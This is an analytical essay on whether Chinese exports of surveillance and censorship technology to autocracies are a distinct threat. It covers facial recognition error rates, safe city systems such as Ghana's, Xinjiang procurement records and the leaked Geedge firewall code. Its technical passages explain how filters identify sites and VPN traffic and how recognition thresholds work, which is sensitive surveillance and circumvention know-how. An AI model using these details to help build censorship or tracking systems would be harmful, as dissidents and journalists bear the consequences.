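# Chinese surveillance and censorship technology in other autocracies: is it a distinct threat?

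## The claim, its terms and what would make the threat distinct

Chinese companies sell governments equipment to watch people and control what they can read, such as street cameras with facial recognition, police command centres, and network hardware that can log or block internet traffic. Many of the buyers are autocracies. Since about 2018, politicians and researchers, particularly in the United States, have described these sales as a danger to political freedom well beyond China.

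That description conflates two questions: whether the exports are dangerous, and whether they are a *distinct* danger, meaning one that autocrats' own efforts and other countries' suppliers would not have created anyway. The exports could be dangerous without being distinct in this sense.

In February 2017, during a political crisis in Cameroon's English-speaking regions, the government announced a contract with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the front page of its own newspaper, which suggests that it wanted people to know about the deal. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) reports that the contract covered 1,500 cameras, 2,000 portable listening devices that also had cameras, and nine command centres.

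The effect of the Chinese export depends on what President Paul Biya's government would have done if Huawei had turned the contract down. If the government would have gone without cameras, any harm the cameras caused protesters is an effect of the export. If it would have bought similar cameras from a European or Israeli company within the year, very little of that harm is due to the export, although the protesters are just as exposed.

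### Terms and indices

An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Surveillance means collecting information on where people go and what they do, say and read. Censorship means stopping people from publishing or reading something. Digital repression is the use of digital tools to watch, silence, block or punish political opponents. A traffic camera becomes a tool of digital repression only when it is used this way, for example when the police use it to find the organiser of a march.

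Surveillance and censorship can conflict. Carter and Carter point out that face recognition and location tracking help a government pick out individual dissidents, while an internet shutdown stops a crowd from coordinating but deprives the government of the intelligence it would have gathered from people's messages. Shutdowns may also be technically easier, so a government with poor technicians may manage a shutdown but fail at surveillance.

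Researchers mostly use two indices to classify countries by regime type. The older one, Polity, runs from −10 (a hereditary monarchy) to +10 (a consolidated democracy) and, according to the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project*, combines six measures of how a country chooses its executive, what constrains that executive and how open political competition is. The Center suggests treating −10 to −6 as autocracy, −5 to +5 as a mixed type and +6 to +10 as democracy.

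Some researchers divide the Polity scale at other points. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) groups all countries scoring below 6 as "autocracies and weak democracies" and compares them with mature democracies, which score 7 or more. As worded, these definitions leave out countries scoring exactly 6. A weak democracy in this sense holds elections but scores too low to count as mature. The public Polity scores stop at 2018, and the Center for Systemic Peace, which produces them, lost its US government funding in February 2020.

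The other index comes from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. V-Dem's main indices run from 0 to 1. V-Dem also sorts countries into closed autocracies, which have no multiparty elections for the executive; electoral autocracies, which hold such elections but not free and fair ones; electoral democracies; and liberal democracies, which add courts and legislatures that restrain the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Allowing for measurement error, it puts the number of autocracies between 84 and 105.

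The choice of cut-off sometimes hardly affects the results. Carter and Carter draw their line at 0.42 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, and their main findings hold at cut-offs of 0.33, 0.5 and 0.6. But how one large country is classified can change a total a lot. Indonesia is the biggest recipient in their data on Huawei projects from 2000 to 2017, and it counts there as a democracy. Democracies received about 55% of the value with Indonesia included, but autocracies received nearly 70% if it is left out. Nord and colleagues now class Indonesia as an electoral autocracy, though it is close enough to the line that it could be a democracy.

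### From the Golden Shield to a policy concern

The Chinese government brought the internet under state control by formal order in 1996, when about 150,000 people in China were online. Within a year *Wired* magazine was writing about the "Great Firewall of China", according to *Exporting digital authoritarianism* (Polyakova and Meserole, 2019). The Great Firewall is China's national system for filtering and monitoring internet traffic. At first it worked mainly at the few gateways connecting Chinese networks to the rest of the world.

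The Golden Shield, which the Communist Party launched in 1998, had a different purpose. *China's Golden Shield* (Walton 2001) described a plan to link a gigantic database on citizens to a surveillance network of cameras, smart cards, credit records, and face and speech recognition. China could not build this alone, and it became the first big autocratic importer of surveillance technology in this history. The Golden Shield was a central feature of a security trade show in Beijing in November 2000 that drew about 300 companies from more than 16 countries, and Walton detailed what the Canadian company Nortel Networks was contributing to the project.

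The direction of trade then reversed. In 2010 Huawei began marketing "safe city" systems abroad, which are packages of cameras, recognition software, data storage and a police command centre, sold mainly to governments. From 2015 the Chinese government promoted telecommunications projects abroad as a Digital Silk Road, the digital branch of its Belt and Road programme of overseas infrastructure. Documents leaked from the Chinese company Geedge Networks show that filtering equipment has been exported too.

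Concern became widespread in 2018. *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*, a report for the American organisation Freedom House (Shahbaz 2018), found that Chinese officials had held trainings or seminars on media and information management with representatives of 36 of the 65 countries it covered. It also found that Chinese companies had installed internet or mobile equipment in at least 38 countries. Newspaper investigations followed in 2019, including ones into a Chinese-built camera network in Ecuador and Huawei technicians who helped Ugandan police spy on an opposition politician. Polyakova and Meserole counted at least 18 countries using Chinese surveillance systems. By January 2020 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, was warning that China was exporting its facial recognition systems.

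Those counts measure different things, including training seminars, sales, face recognition systems and general-purpose mobile networks that a government may use for surveillance. *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism* (Weiss, 2020) cites research by Maria Repnikova suggesting that the trainings serve more to show off China's success than to teach anyone how to copy it.

The label "digital authoritarianism" is also loose. Polyakova and Meserole define it as authoritarian regimes' use of digital technology to "surveil, repress, and manipulate domestic and foreign populations". This includes Russian disinformation aimed at voters abroad, which is very different from surveillance cameras in Yaoundé. They treat both China and Russia as exporters, and Russia's model as the cheaper one. Amnesty International's *Vernetzte Repression* (2026) adds Iran.

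### Six claims

The full case for a distinct threat contains six claims, and it is possible to accept some of them while rejecting others:

1. The exported tools suit political control.
2. They go disproportionately to autocracies.
3. Buyers use them against dissent.
4. They increase repression.
5. Other suppliers would not provide the same.
6. The Chinese state or its companies keep influence over the systems after the sale.

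For the exports to threaten people in the buying country at all, the tools must be suitable for use against dissent, buyers must use them that way, and repression must rise as a result. If police use a Huawei camera to find a dissident they would have found anyway by asking the neighbours, they have used it against dissent without increasing repression.

Even if Chinese companies sold equally to every kind of government, people in autocracies would still live under the cameras, so the threat does not depend on the companies selling disproportionately to autocracies. A tilt towards autocracies makes the problem bigger and is a clue to why governments buy, but it could arise from demand alone, if autocrats everywhere want surveillance technology and China happens to be the largest seller.

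To get from a threat to a distinct one, the argument needs either the claim about other suppliers or the claim about lasting influence. The first of these comes down to a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the Chinese export, and simple arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. Let *E* be the extra repression a government carries out because it has the system, compared with having none. Let *p* be the probability that, without the Chinese seller, it would have obtained an equally good system somewhere else. On average the Chinese export then adds

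(1 − *p*) × *E*.

If *p* is 0.8, four fifths of the harm would have happened anyway, and if *p* is close to zero, the Chinese sale caused nearly all of it. These numbers are made up, and *p* is hard to estimate because it concerns purchases that never took place. A study could measure *E* accurately without settling whether the threat is distinct.

Weiss raised an early version of this problem and added another. Governments that buy surveillance systems differ from those that considered them and declined. A ruler who already plans a crackdown may buy cameras as part of it, so comparing the two groups could overstate how much repression the cameras cause. Weiss also asks what politics would have looked like if the government had relied on older methods of repression instead. Those methods are not necessarily milder, since a government that cannot identify the organisers of a protest may arrest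 everyone in the square.

Influence can make a threat distinct even when *p* equals 1. Suppose the buyer could have bought an identical system elsewhere, but only with the Chinese one can the supplier access the system after installing it, or Beijing threaten to withdraw maintenance. That danger is partly to the buyer, and it exists even if repression does not rise. But American, French and Israeli suppliers may keep access or leverage of their own, so showing that this threat is specific to China also requires a comparison with them.

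### An autocrat with a choice of sellers

In a hypothetical case, an autocrat who has just survived a month of protests wants a safe city system for the capital. A Chinese company and a European one offer identical systems at the same price and on the same terms, and the autocrat picks the Chinese one. Leaving aside any influence the seller keeps, the capital would have the same surveillance without China, because the autocrat would have bought the European system. This is true even though the purchase may be terrible for the protesters and the company may well deserve blame for the sale.

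The Chinese system could also be cheaper. Carter and Carter report that Huawei's telecommunications equipment costs as much as 30% less than competitors', thanks partly to state subsidies and to loans on favourable terms from China's Exim Bank, which finances exports. If the full discount applied to cameras, a budget that bought 1,000 from the European company would buy about 1,430 from Huawei. This would change little for a rich Gulf monarchy, but it may determine whether a poor government can buy a system at all. A loan can matter more than the discount, because repayment then comes due years after the protests. Carter and Carter also find that poorer countries are more likely to receive Huawei projects. This is consistent with low prices attracting buyers, though poorer countries may also just have more networks left to build.

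At the same price as the alternative, the Chinese system might still recognise faces more accurately, or include functions that Chinese police forces asked for and no democratic customer would order. Polyakova and Meserole judged in 2019 that many Chinese products already competed on quality as well as cost. The distinct harm then comes only from the extra capability that the autocrat's police can use. Some governments have bought advanced tools and struggled to operate them, so help from the seller's engineers is also part of quality, possibly the most important part.

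Finally, the two offers may differ in their conditions of sale. The European company might need an export licence, which its government could refuse on human rights grounds, or it might insist on the right to cut off support after abuse. If those conditions would stop the sale or restrain the police, a Chinese seller without them lets the police do more than they otherwise could. If the licence is always granted and the company never cuts off support, the two offers are again the same. Secrecy is also a condition of sale, and many buyers would pay for it. Huawei's safe city contract in Mauritius, a democracy, required the police and the telecoms company to invoke confidentiality when civil society groups asked about it.

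The size of the distinct threat will therefore differ from buyer to buyer. Saudi Arabia has bought from Huawei but also from American, British and Japanese companies, as Weiss notes, citing the political scientist Steven Feldstein. Chinese supply makes less difference to a government with that many sellers than to a poor government with only one lender.

### Chinese exports and AI exports

"Chinese surveillance technology" and "AI surveillance" only partly overlap. Communications projects make up about 90% of the value of the Huawei projects in Carter and Carter's data, and energy projects make up most of the rest. A mobile network with equipment for inspecting traffic can help a government block websites using little or no AI. In Venezuela, the Chinese company ZTE helped build a national identity card tied to a database of party membership, social media use and medical histories. A government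 can use such a database to reward loyalists without any AI.

AI comes from many countries. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including American licence plate readers and British police vans with live facial recognition. In both democracies and autocracies, they found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as police use of pooled administrative data and human checks that users ignore. They chose the cases partly because they were well documented, so the comparison cannot establish how common such features are. It also examines systems only where they operate, so it does not show whether an American or Dutch supplier would sell the same system to an autocrat. It does show that a country can have AI systems with these features without importing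 them from China.

Mixing up the two categories can produce apparent disagreements. Beraja and colleagues, who count deals in facial recognition and related AI, find that China's exports lean towards autocracies and weak democracies, while American exports do not. Carter and Carter, who count Huawei projects of every sort, find no lean towards autocracies after controlling for factors such as population, income and Chinese aid. Both findings can be true, because autocrats may be especially keen to buy Chinese facial recognition but no keener than other governments to buy cheap Chinese phone networks.

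## Recognising faces and vehicles in public places

Facial recognition software works in much the same way whoever makes it.

### From a face to an alert

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the process into stages. The software first finds a face in the picture and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth are in the positions the next stage requires. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, called a vector. During training, the network learned to produce similar vectors for photographs of the same person, even if the light or hairstyle has changed, and dissimilar vectors for different people. Finally, the software compares the new vector with a stored one and calculates a similarity score, *s*.

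The system declares a match if the score, *s*, is at least a threshold, *T*. The system's owner chooses *T*, and Grother treats that choice as a matter of policy. A lower threshold catches more of the people the police want but also flags more strangers.

The easier use of this comparison is to check one person's identity. The software only has to decide whether a face belongs to the person on an identity card, and the card number then links to whatever else the police have on file. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes such a check at a shopping mall in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live. In the summer of 2019 Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, put her identity card on a scanner there and looked into a camera. An alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside. Outside her own police precinct Zhou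 usually pretended that she had left her card at home, but this time she had forgotten to.

A camera above a public square has to search for many people at once. It has no card to start from, so the software compares each passer-by with every face on a watchlist, the set of people the police have told the system to look for. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers with probability *f*, and the watchlist holds *N* faces. If the comparisons are independent, an innocent passer-by matches at least one of those faces with probability

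1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* ≈ *N* × *f*, as long as *N* × *f* is small.

If the false match rate *f* is one in a million per comparison and the watchlist has 1,000 people, an innocent person who is scanned has a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm. If the police expand the list to 10,000 people without changing the match threshold, that chance rises to about 1%, so ten times as many innocent people set off an alarm.

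Police can also search after the event, for example with a photograph from a demonstration. The software may return a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, for an officer to look through, without applying the threshold. This always produces candidates, even when the person photographed is not in the database.

### Ten listed people in a crowd of 100,000

Suppose that 100,000 people pass through a railway station and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system has a hit rate of 90%, so it flags nine of the ten. It also has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which sounds tiny, but it applies to the other 99,990 people and produces about 100 false alerts. The share of alerts that are right is

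9 ÷ (9 + 100) ≈ 8%.

About eleven out of twelve alerts point to the wrong person. Raising the hit rate to 100% would increase the share of correct alerts to only 9%, because innocent people outnumber listed ones by about 10,000 to one. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would increase that share to almost half.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on who is in the crowd. If 200 people from the same watchlist attend an opposition rally of 100,000, the system produces 180 correct alerts and still about 100 false ones, so 64% are correct. An alert from the same cameras is therefore much more likely to be correct at a gathering of the government's opponents than at a station.

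Even if only 8% of the people flagged are on the list, that may satisfy a government that tolerates wrongful detention. If officers stop everyone the system flags, they stop 100 innocent people to find nine listed ones. The system is therefore worth using if the government values catching a listed person more than about eleven times as much as it minds stopping an innocent one. A stop may be only a two-minute identity card check. Without the system, officers would have to check 100,000 people instead of 109.

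False matches cause more trouble for the police in a democracy than in an autocracy. Grother's slides include two wrongful arrests in the United States, of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, and list the consequences of a false match as "bad press, money". Both are smaller problems where the government controls the newspapers and the courts, so police there can set a lower match threshold. Research links police facial recognition in China to less protest, so the technology may deter people even if it makes frequent errors.

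Human review removes some errors, but people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. Grother rates software as far better at this, especially when the reviewer is tired, untrained or short of time.

### What NIST's tests have found

NIST tests algorithms that developers submit from around the world, and the best ones rarely fail on good photographs. In NIST's July 2024 report, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at the same 0.1% false alarm rate as in the station example, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The largest such tests use police mugshots, whose subjects stand still and face the camera.

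People walking past a camera are harder to recognise. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same recordings. In one test, actors walked through a concourse covered by ten professional cameras, and the software searched for them among 48,000 stored faces. With the threshold set to allow ten false alarms in about 48 hours of footage, the best 2015 algorithm missed 35% of the people it should have found, and the best 2024 algorithm missed 5%. In a public space with some older cameras and a smaller database, the miss rate fell from 26% to 1%. Distance still limits the technology. With a long lens and cooperative subjects, recognition was possible at 300 metres but much worse at 650 metres.

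A 90% hit rate is therefore no longer optimistic for a well-placed camera with recent software, but many police forces have neither. Faces turned away from the camera increase both misses and false matches, and very small, blurred faces can produce high scores between strangers. Old photographs also cause errors, particularly photographs of young people. One 2024 algorithm from the American company Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored picture was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. A government that bought its system in the 2010s and never updated the software may have something closer to the 2014 versions.

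Accuracy also varies between groups of people. In one of Grother's examples, the same threshold gave false alerts for about one in 1,300 men from eastern Europe but one in 16 women from East Asia. In a crowd of 100,000, the first rate would produce about 77 false alerts and the second more than 6,000. Buyers who keep a threshold chosen for another population may get far more false alerts than they expected.

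Chinese algorithms are among the best in these tests, but they have close rivals. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that more than 350 algorithms have entered NIST's identity verification test, and that those of the Chinese company CloudWalk remain among the most accurate. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that CloudWalk also led several categories of an earlier search test, in which the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a database of 12 million mugshots. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the newest round of the search test. On accuracy alone, an autocrat could find a comparable algorithm outside China. The 2024 video test is less useful for comparing street systems because its eleven developers did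 not include Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua or CloudWalk.

### Number plates, clothing and apparent ethnicity

Number plates are easier to recognise than faces. Governments design them to be legible, and the software only has to find the plate, read the characters and look them up in a register. A correct reading identifies the vehicle and its registered owner, but not necessarily the driver. Data from plate readers at a few checkpoints can be used to reconstruct many of the journeys into and out of a city.

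Other software sorts people on screen by features such as clothing, posture or apparent gender without identifying them, so an officer can look for a man in a yellow jacket without knowing his name or face. In *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, a *Financial Times* investigation, Olcott (2026) found that police in the Chinese city of Datong were seeking cameras with these functions. Newer products from Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, can retrieve footage from a written request such as "a woman wearing a red hat", whereas its previous system needed a picture. The change mainly saves labour, because officers no longer have to watch hours of recordings to find someone they can describe but not identify.

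Software that detects apparent ethnicity works in a similar way, except that the label is "Uyghur" or "not Han" (the Han are China's majority ethnic group). A watchlist requires the police to have singled someone out, but an ethnic alarm flags everyone the software assigns to the group, including people on whom the police have no file. Even a perfectly accurate version would flag people who have done nothing wrong.

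### The command centre

A safe city system combines these tools. Its cameras send video over a network to a data centre, which stores the footage, and to a control room, where police watch live pictures and receive alerts. *Safety and regulating risks* (Roberts, 2023) describes Ghana's system. In 2012 the government signed a $176 million contract with Huawei and another Chinese company, Beijing Everyway, for 800 cameras. A second contract in 2018 added 8,400 more, with $200 million from China's Exim Bank and $35.5 million from Barclays Bank of Ghana. The project also includes 50 number plate readers at checkpoints, a larger data centre with a backup, a video network and video analysis software. Huawei supplies the facial recognition.

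Recognition can happen in the data centre or in the camera. Olcott reports that Chinese suppliers now build chips into cameras to analyse footage on the spot, which speeds up alerts and cuts computing bills. The new cameras can cost three times as much as older ones, so some Chinese authorities keep their old cameras and replace only the servers between them and the data centre. A foreign buyer with an ageing Chinese system could presumably upgrade it in the same way.

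An alert becomes much more useful once it leads to other records. If the stored face is linked to a national identity number, the computer can use it to find the person's phone, registered vehicles and recent train tickets. Police who lose sight of someone on camera can then follow the phone, and a ticket purchase can show where the person is going tomorrow. Chinascope, summarising a Deutsche Welle report of May 2026, describes a similar Chinese police system. It alerts officers when certain foreign journalists enter their district, and uses surveillance footage to map who meets whom and for how long. Payment records and ticket purchases let the police anticipate a journalist's route and put pressure on sources before the interview.

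Joining the records is difficult even in China. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed about 76,000 government procurement notices from 2004 to 2020 and judged the coordination of the country's cameras "partial at best". Six years later, Olcott still found ageing hardware, fragmented software and local governments that had delayed or missed payments.

### Xinjiang and the C4ADS study

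The best-known attempt to combine surveillance data is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang. It gathers information from sources such as checkpoints, cameras and phones, flags people as suspicious and prompts officers to investigate them. Police use it through a phone app, which Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered. The organisation concluded that Xinjiang's systems are particularly intrusive, but that their basic designs resemble those the police are planning and building across China.

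C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found in government records that signs of ethnic identity can trigger surveillance in Xinjiang, and that people the authorities rate as high risk can face interrogation, coerced labour or detention. A 2024 contract for a vocational school in the region covered a system to track students' movements, meals and curfew compliance in real time. It specified American processors, graphics cards and facial recognition hardware.

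*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), C4ADS's broader study, was published in September 2026 and covers Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It draws on about 346,000 procurement records, which show what officials set out to buy and from whom. C4ADS searched the records for 165 Chinese terms related to digital surveillance and flagged any contract containing at least two, since a single term might appear in an order for school computers. The search flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang, according to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026).

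Kondi finds that police bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment and are acquiring AI that recognises people from their bodies. In Xinjiang, however, they are the listed buyer in only 55 of the 368 flagged contracts, or 15%. They may still be the largest single group of buyers there, but other parts of the state account for most of the contracts. The true number of police contracts could be higher, because the authorities may not publish the most sensitive ones.

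The records include the term "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm", one of the examples that *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) took from the study. The term is strong evidence that Chinese officials have wanted an ethnic alarm as a separate function, but it does not show how many cameras have one or how often the alarm is wrong.

The suppliers are mostly Chinese. Distributors, especially the three big state telecommunications companies, win many of the contracts and deliver equipment from manufacturers such as Hikvision and Uniview, both under US sanctions. Foreign companies also supply some systems. For example, a Hong Kong subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 to provide the Hong Kong police with fingerprint and palm print systems.

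Kondi also traces how the methods spread from a prototype in Tibet to a much larger version in Xinjiang, and then to Hong Kong and Inner Mongolia. Beijing governs all four places, so their spread is poor evidence that a foreign government could adopt the whole arrangement by buying the equipment.

### What the five companies sell abroad

According to an Associated Press investigation carried by Religion News Service, Chinese companies supply surveillance technology to at least 150 countries, including cameras in Vietnam and city-wide monitoring systems in Kenya. Hikvision and Dahua are the world's two largest makers of security products by revenue, according to UHRP's *Surveillance Tech Series*, and a research institute of a state-owned electronics group founded Hikvision. The telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE sell whole "safe city" packages, and CloudWalk specialises in the recognition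 software.

In the table below, "documented abroad" means there is public evidence of a sale or agreement with a foreign buyer. "Advertised abroad" means the company offers the product to foreign customers. "Known only in China" means the public evidence comes from Chinese police forces and their suppliers.

| Capability | Company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Street cameras with facial recognition, data centre and control room | Huawei | Documented abroad (Ghana) |
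| Number plate readers at checkpoints | Huawei and Beijing Everyway | Documented abroad (Ghana) |
| Safe city packages bought with Chinese loans | Huawei, ZTE | Documented abroad (African governments) |
| Identity card tied to a national database | ZTE | Documented abroad (Venezuela) |
| Facial recognition software for a government | CloudWalk | Documented abroad as an agreement (Zimbabwe) |
| Security cameras | Hikvision, Dahua | Documented abroad |
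| Facial recognition and number plate cameras | Hikvision, Dahua | Advertised abroad |
| "Smart policing" systems | Hikvision | Advertised abroad |
| Search of footage by written description | Hikvision | Advertised abroad; police use reported in China |
| Alarm for people who are not Han | Suppliers to Chinese police | Known only in China |
| Automatic alerts and maps of contacts from joined camera, payment and ticket records | Suppliers to Chinese police | Known only in China |

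A documented sale is limited evidence of what a system does in practice. Ghana's contracts show what the government paid for, but not how many of the 9,200 cameras work, how many faces are on the watchlist or what threshold the police have set for a match. CloudWalk's agreement with Zimbabwe is better known for offering the company access to Zimbabweans' faces, and it does not show that a working system followed.

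The capabilities known only in China depend heavily on records that the Chinese state already has. Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) cites a United Nations report on how much the payment and messaging apps WeChat and Alipay reveal about their users' daily lives. A government whose citizens pay in cash and share unregistered phones has much less to connect its cameras to, whatever equipment it buys. It may not even have a usable photograph of most adults. ZTE's work on Venezuela's identity card matters because the database behind the card would provide much of what a command centre needs if the government connected its cameras to it.

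## Filtering and monitoring internet traffic

Almost everything people do online passes through an internet provider's equipment. A government that can give providers orders can put a filter there and may need only a few dozen installations to cover a whole country.

### A web request on its way through a filter

Suppose someone in Yangon tries to open a banned news site on a phone. The phone first looks up the site's numerical address, or IP address, in a directory called the domain name system (DNS). A filter on the provider's network can return a false address, so the site fails to load. If the phone gets the right address, the filter can block all traffic to it, but this also blocks any other sites that share the address.

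Next, the phone and the site set up an encrypted connection. The first message usually still contains the site's name unencrypted, because one server may host thousands of sites and has to select the right one. The filter can read the name and break the connection before any page arrives. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026) lists all three methods among those used by China's Great Firewall.

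Reading the site's name requires deep packet inspection. Internet traffic travels in packets, each with an address and contents. An ordinary router needs only the address, but deep packet inspection equipment also examines the contents to identify the site or app, then checks the result against a set of rules. Each rule sets an action based on a condition such as the site name, app or subscriber. The equipment can let traffic through, slow it down or block it, and can also log it, including traffic it lets through. Slowing traffic can be useful to a censor because users may blame a bad connection.

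What a filter can do also depends on where it sits in the network. A filter that receives only a copy of the traffic can send the phone a forged DNS answer, but it can't stop the true one. A filter directly in the path can discard the true answer. Geedge Networks is a Chinese company that sells national filters. Its main product works in both positions, according to an index of the company's leaked files by Lantern, which makes software for bypassing censorship.

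### What encryption hides

If a website uses no encryption, the filter's operator can read the whole page. With encryption, the operator sees which site a person visited but not what they read there. A government that objects to one Wikipedia article therefore has to block all of Wikipedia or leave the article accessible.

The operator can still see the amount, timing and direction of the data, and the size of the packets. A video call and a text chat look quite different by these measures. A VPN hides the names of the sites, because the filter detects only one encrypted connection to the VPN's server. The censor therefore has to recognise the VPN instead.

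Censors can sometimes block VPNs using only a list of known servers. They can also filter for the characteristic way a VPN program opens a connection, or contact a suspicious server and check whether it responds like a circumvention tool. Some tools try to avoid recognition by encrypting everything from the first byte, but the resulting data looks random, unlike most ordinary traffic, and about half its bits are ones. The Great Firewall has used this by exempting connections in which the share of ones is clearly different from half, or which contain enough readable characters or begin like a common protocol. It then blocks some of the remaining connections, a crude method that requires no decryption.

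Geedge also advertises a function that decrypts web traffic. To do this, equipment between the user and a website normally has to replace the certificate that proves the site's identity, and the browser will warn the user unless someone has set the device to trust the replacement. The function therefore mainly endangers people whose devices or apps accept false certificates, and does not let a government read all encrypted traffic.

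### Geedge Networks and its products

Geedge's co-founder and chief scientist is Fang Binxing, the computer scientist known in China as the "father of the Great Firewall". Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* traces the company to a national laboratory for information security that Fang set up in Beijing in late 2008. Some of the lab's staff formed a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2012. The team took the name MESA, for Massive Effective Stream Analysis, and by 2016 its annual contracts exceeded 35 million, presumably in yuan. Geedge was founded in 2018, and much of its talent, including its chief technology officer, Zheng Chao, came from MESA.

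The company wanted foreign customers. In a January 2024 speech, Fang described a plan to promote Chinese solutions and technologies around the world, with priority for Belt and Road countries, according to *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025). Job advertisements sought people willing to spend three to six months in countries including Pakistan, Malaysia, Bahrain, Algeria and India.

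The core of the system is the Tiangou Secure Gateway (TSG), hardware and software that providers install in their data centres. It performs the deep packet inspection and applies the rules. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), a report by an activist group, cites Geedge's claim that TSG can allow or block more than 1,000 applications based on their behaviour and attributes.

Officials can use Cyber Narrator, the search tool, to query the records that TSG produces. They can, for example, find VPN users or the addresses of the servers those users connect to, and then issue new rules based on the results. A third product, AppSketch, helps identify apps, and the client's own staff can use it to choose which VPNs to block or permit. The client government decides what to censor, using Geedge's technology to identify it.

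### The leak and the tests of the code

Most of what outsiders know about these products comes from a leak on 11 September 2025, when the hacktivist group Enlace Hacktivista published about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge and MESA. About 500 gigabytes of that was a single archive of software packages. The rest included source code, internal manuals, work tickets and customer correspondence.

A group of newspapers and civil society organisations had received the documents earlier. InterSecLab, a digital forensics organisation in the group, spent nine months indexing and translating more than 100,000 of them. Its report, *The Internet Coup* (2025), describes projects in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and an unnamed country labelled A24 in the files, according to Lantern's summary. The report mainly argues that an autocrat can now buy a national firewall as a finished product, without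 years of engineering.

Company manuals and sales material like these may exaggerate what a product does, but the leaked source code allowed a better test. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, built a working copy of TSG from the code and ran it to see which protocols it could read and how its blocking rules were written. They also found quirks, such as the way the software generates random numbers and its odd handling of some messages, and used them as fingerprints to identify TSG or similar systems at work in the Great Firewall. The match is strong evidence that the leaked code is genuine and that TSG is a working product.

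It also means that the common description of Geedge's exports as the Great Firewall itself is too broad. Foreign clients have bought a very capable system related to one part of the Great Firewall, which is a collection of systems built by different teams and contractors. Researchers have characterised three systems in China that inject false DNS answers, and the Geedge code matched only one of them, according to Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*. Inside China, Geedge has also built provincial systems separate from the national one, according to Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System*.

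Ablove and colleagues found flaws in the code. Core components are written in a programming language that makes memory errors easy to introduce, some fragments were copied from third parties, and there is a record of an app database update that caused the inspection software to restart. The researchers concluded that the system's complexity makes it harder to evade and to maintain. Developers of circumvention tools may now be able to exploit its bugs.

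### Matching the files to real blocking

In *Geedge Cases* (2026), Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues examined which websites in the leak were actually blocked. They extracted every string that looked like a web domain, about 14.4 million, and discarded those that did not lead to a working address. They tested the remaining 6.9 million from China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria, 25 times each to catch intermittent blocking. In China they looked for forged DNS answers, and in the other three countries they checked whether the connection broke when they sent the site's name.

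| Place of test | Blocked domains from the leak | Blocked among the million most popular sites |
|---|---|---|
| China | 218,339 | 7,821 |
| Pakistan | 113,796 | 19,406 |
| Myanmar | 3,131 | 1,713 |
| Algeria | 299 | 86 |

The figures do not show that Pakistan censors more popular sites than China does. The test in China covered only one of the several blocking methods used there. In the other three countries, the sign of blocking was a broken connection, which is a less reliable signal. Much of the blocking is also not political. One file in the leak, a list of adult websites, contains 24,219 of the censored domains.

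Nearly 299,000 of the blocked domains appeared on neither of the two lists that researchers normally test, so earlier measurements had probably missed much censorship. But the blocking of a site in Pakistan does not prove that Geedge's equipment blocked it. The leak contains few block lists, because Geedge treated those as customer data, and many of the leaked domains come from monitoring or research. Any country that censors would block some of them. The results do show that these sites were blocked in countries where other evidence places Geedge's equipment.

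### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan was apparently Geedge's first foreign customer, according to The Diplomat's *Did Kazakhstan Import a Commercialized Version of China's Great Firewall?* (2025). The project's name in the files is K18. According to Lantern's index, one configuration file dated 30 January 2019 names the capital, Astana, and Kazakhtelecom, the country's dominant operator. Other files contain settings for more than a dozen cities. In October 2020, someone working from a "K18-2 Control Center" changed the deployment code using an account of CEIEC, a Chinese state-owned exporter.

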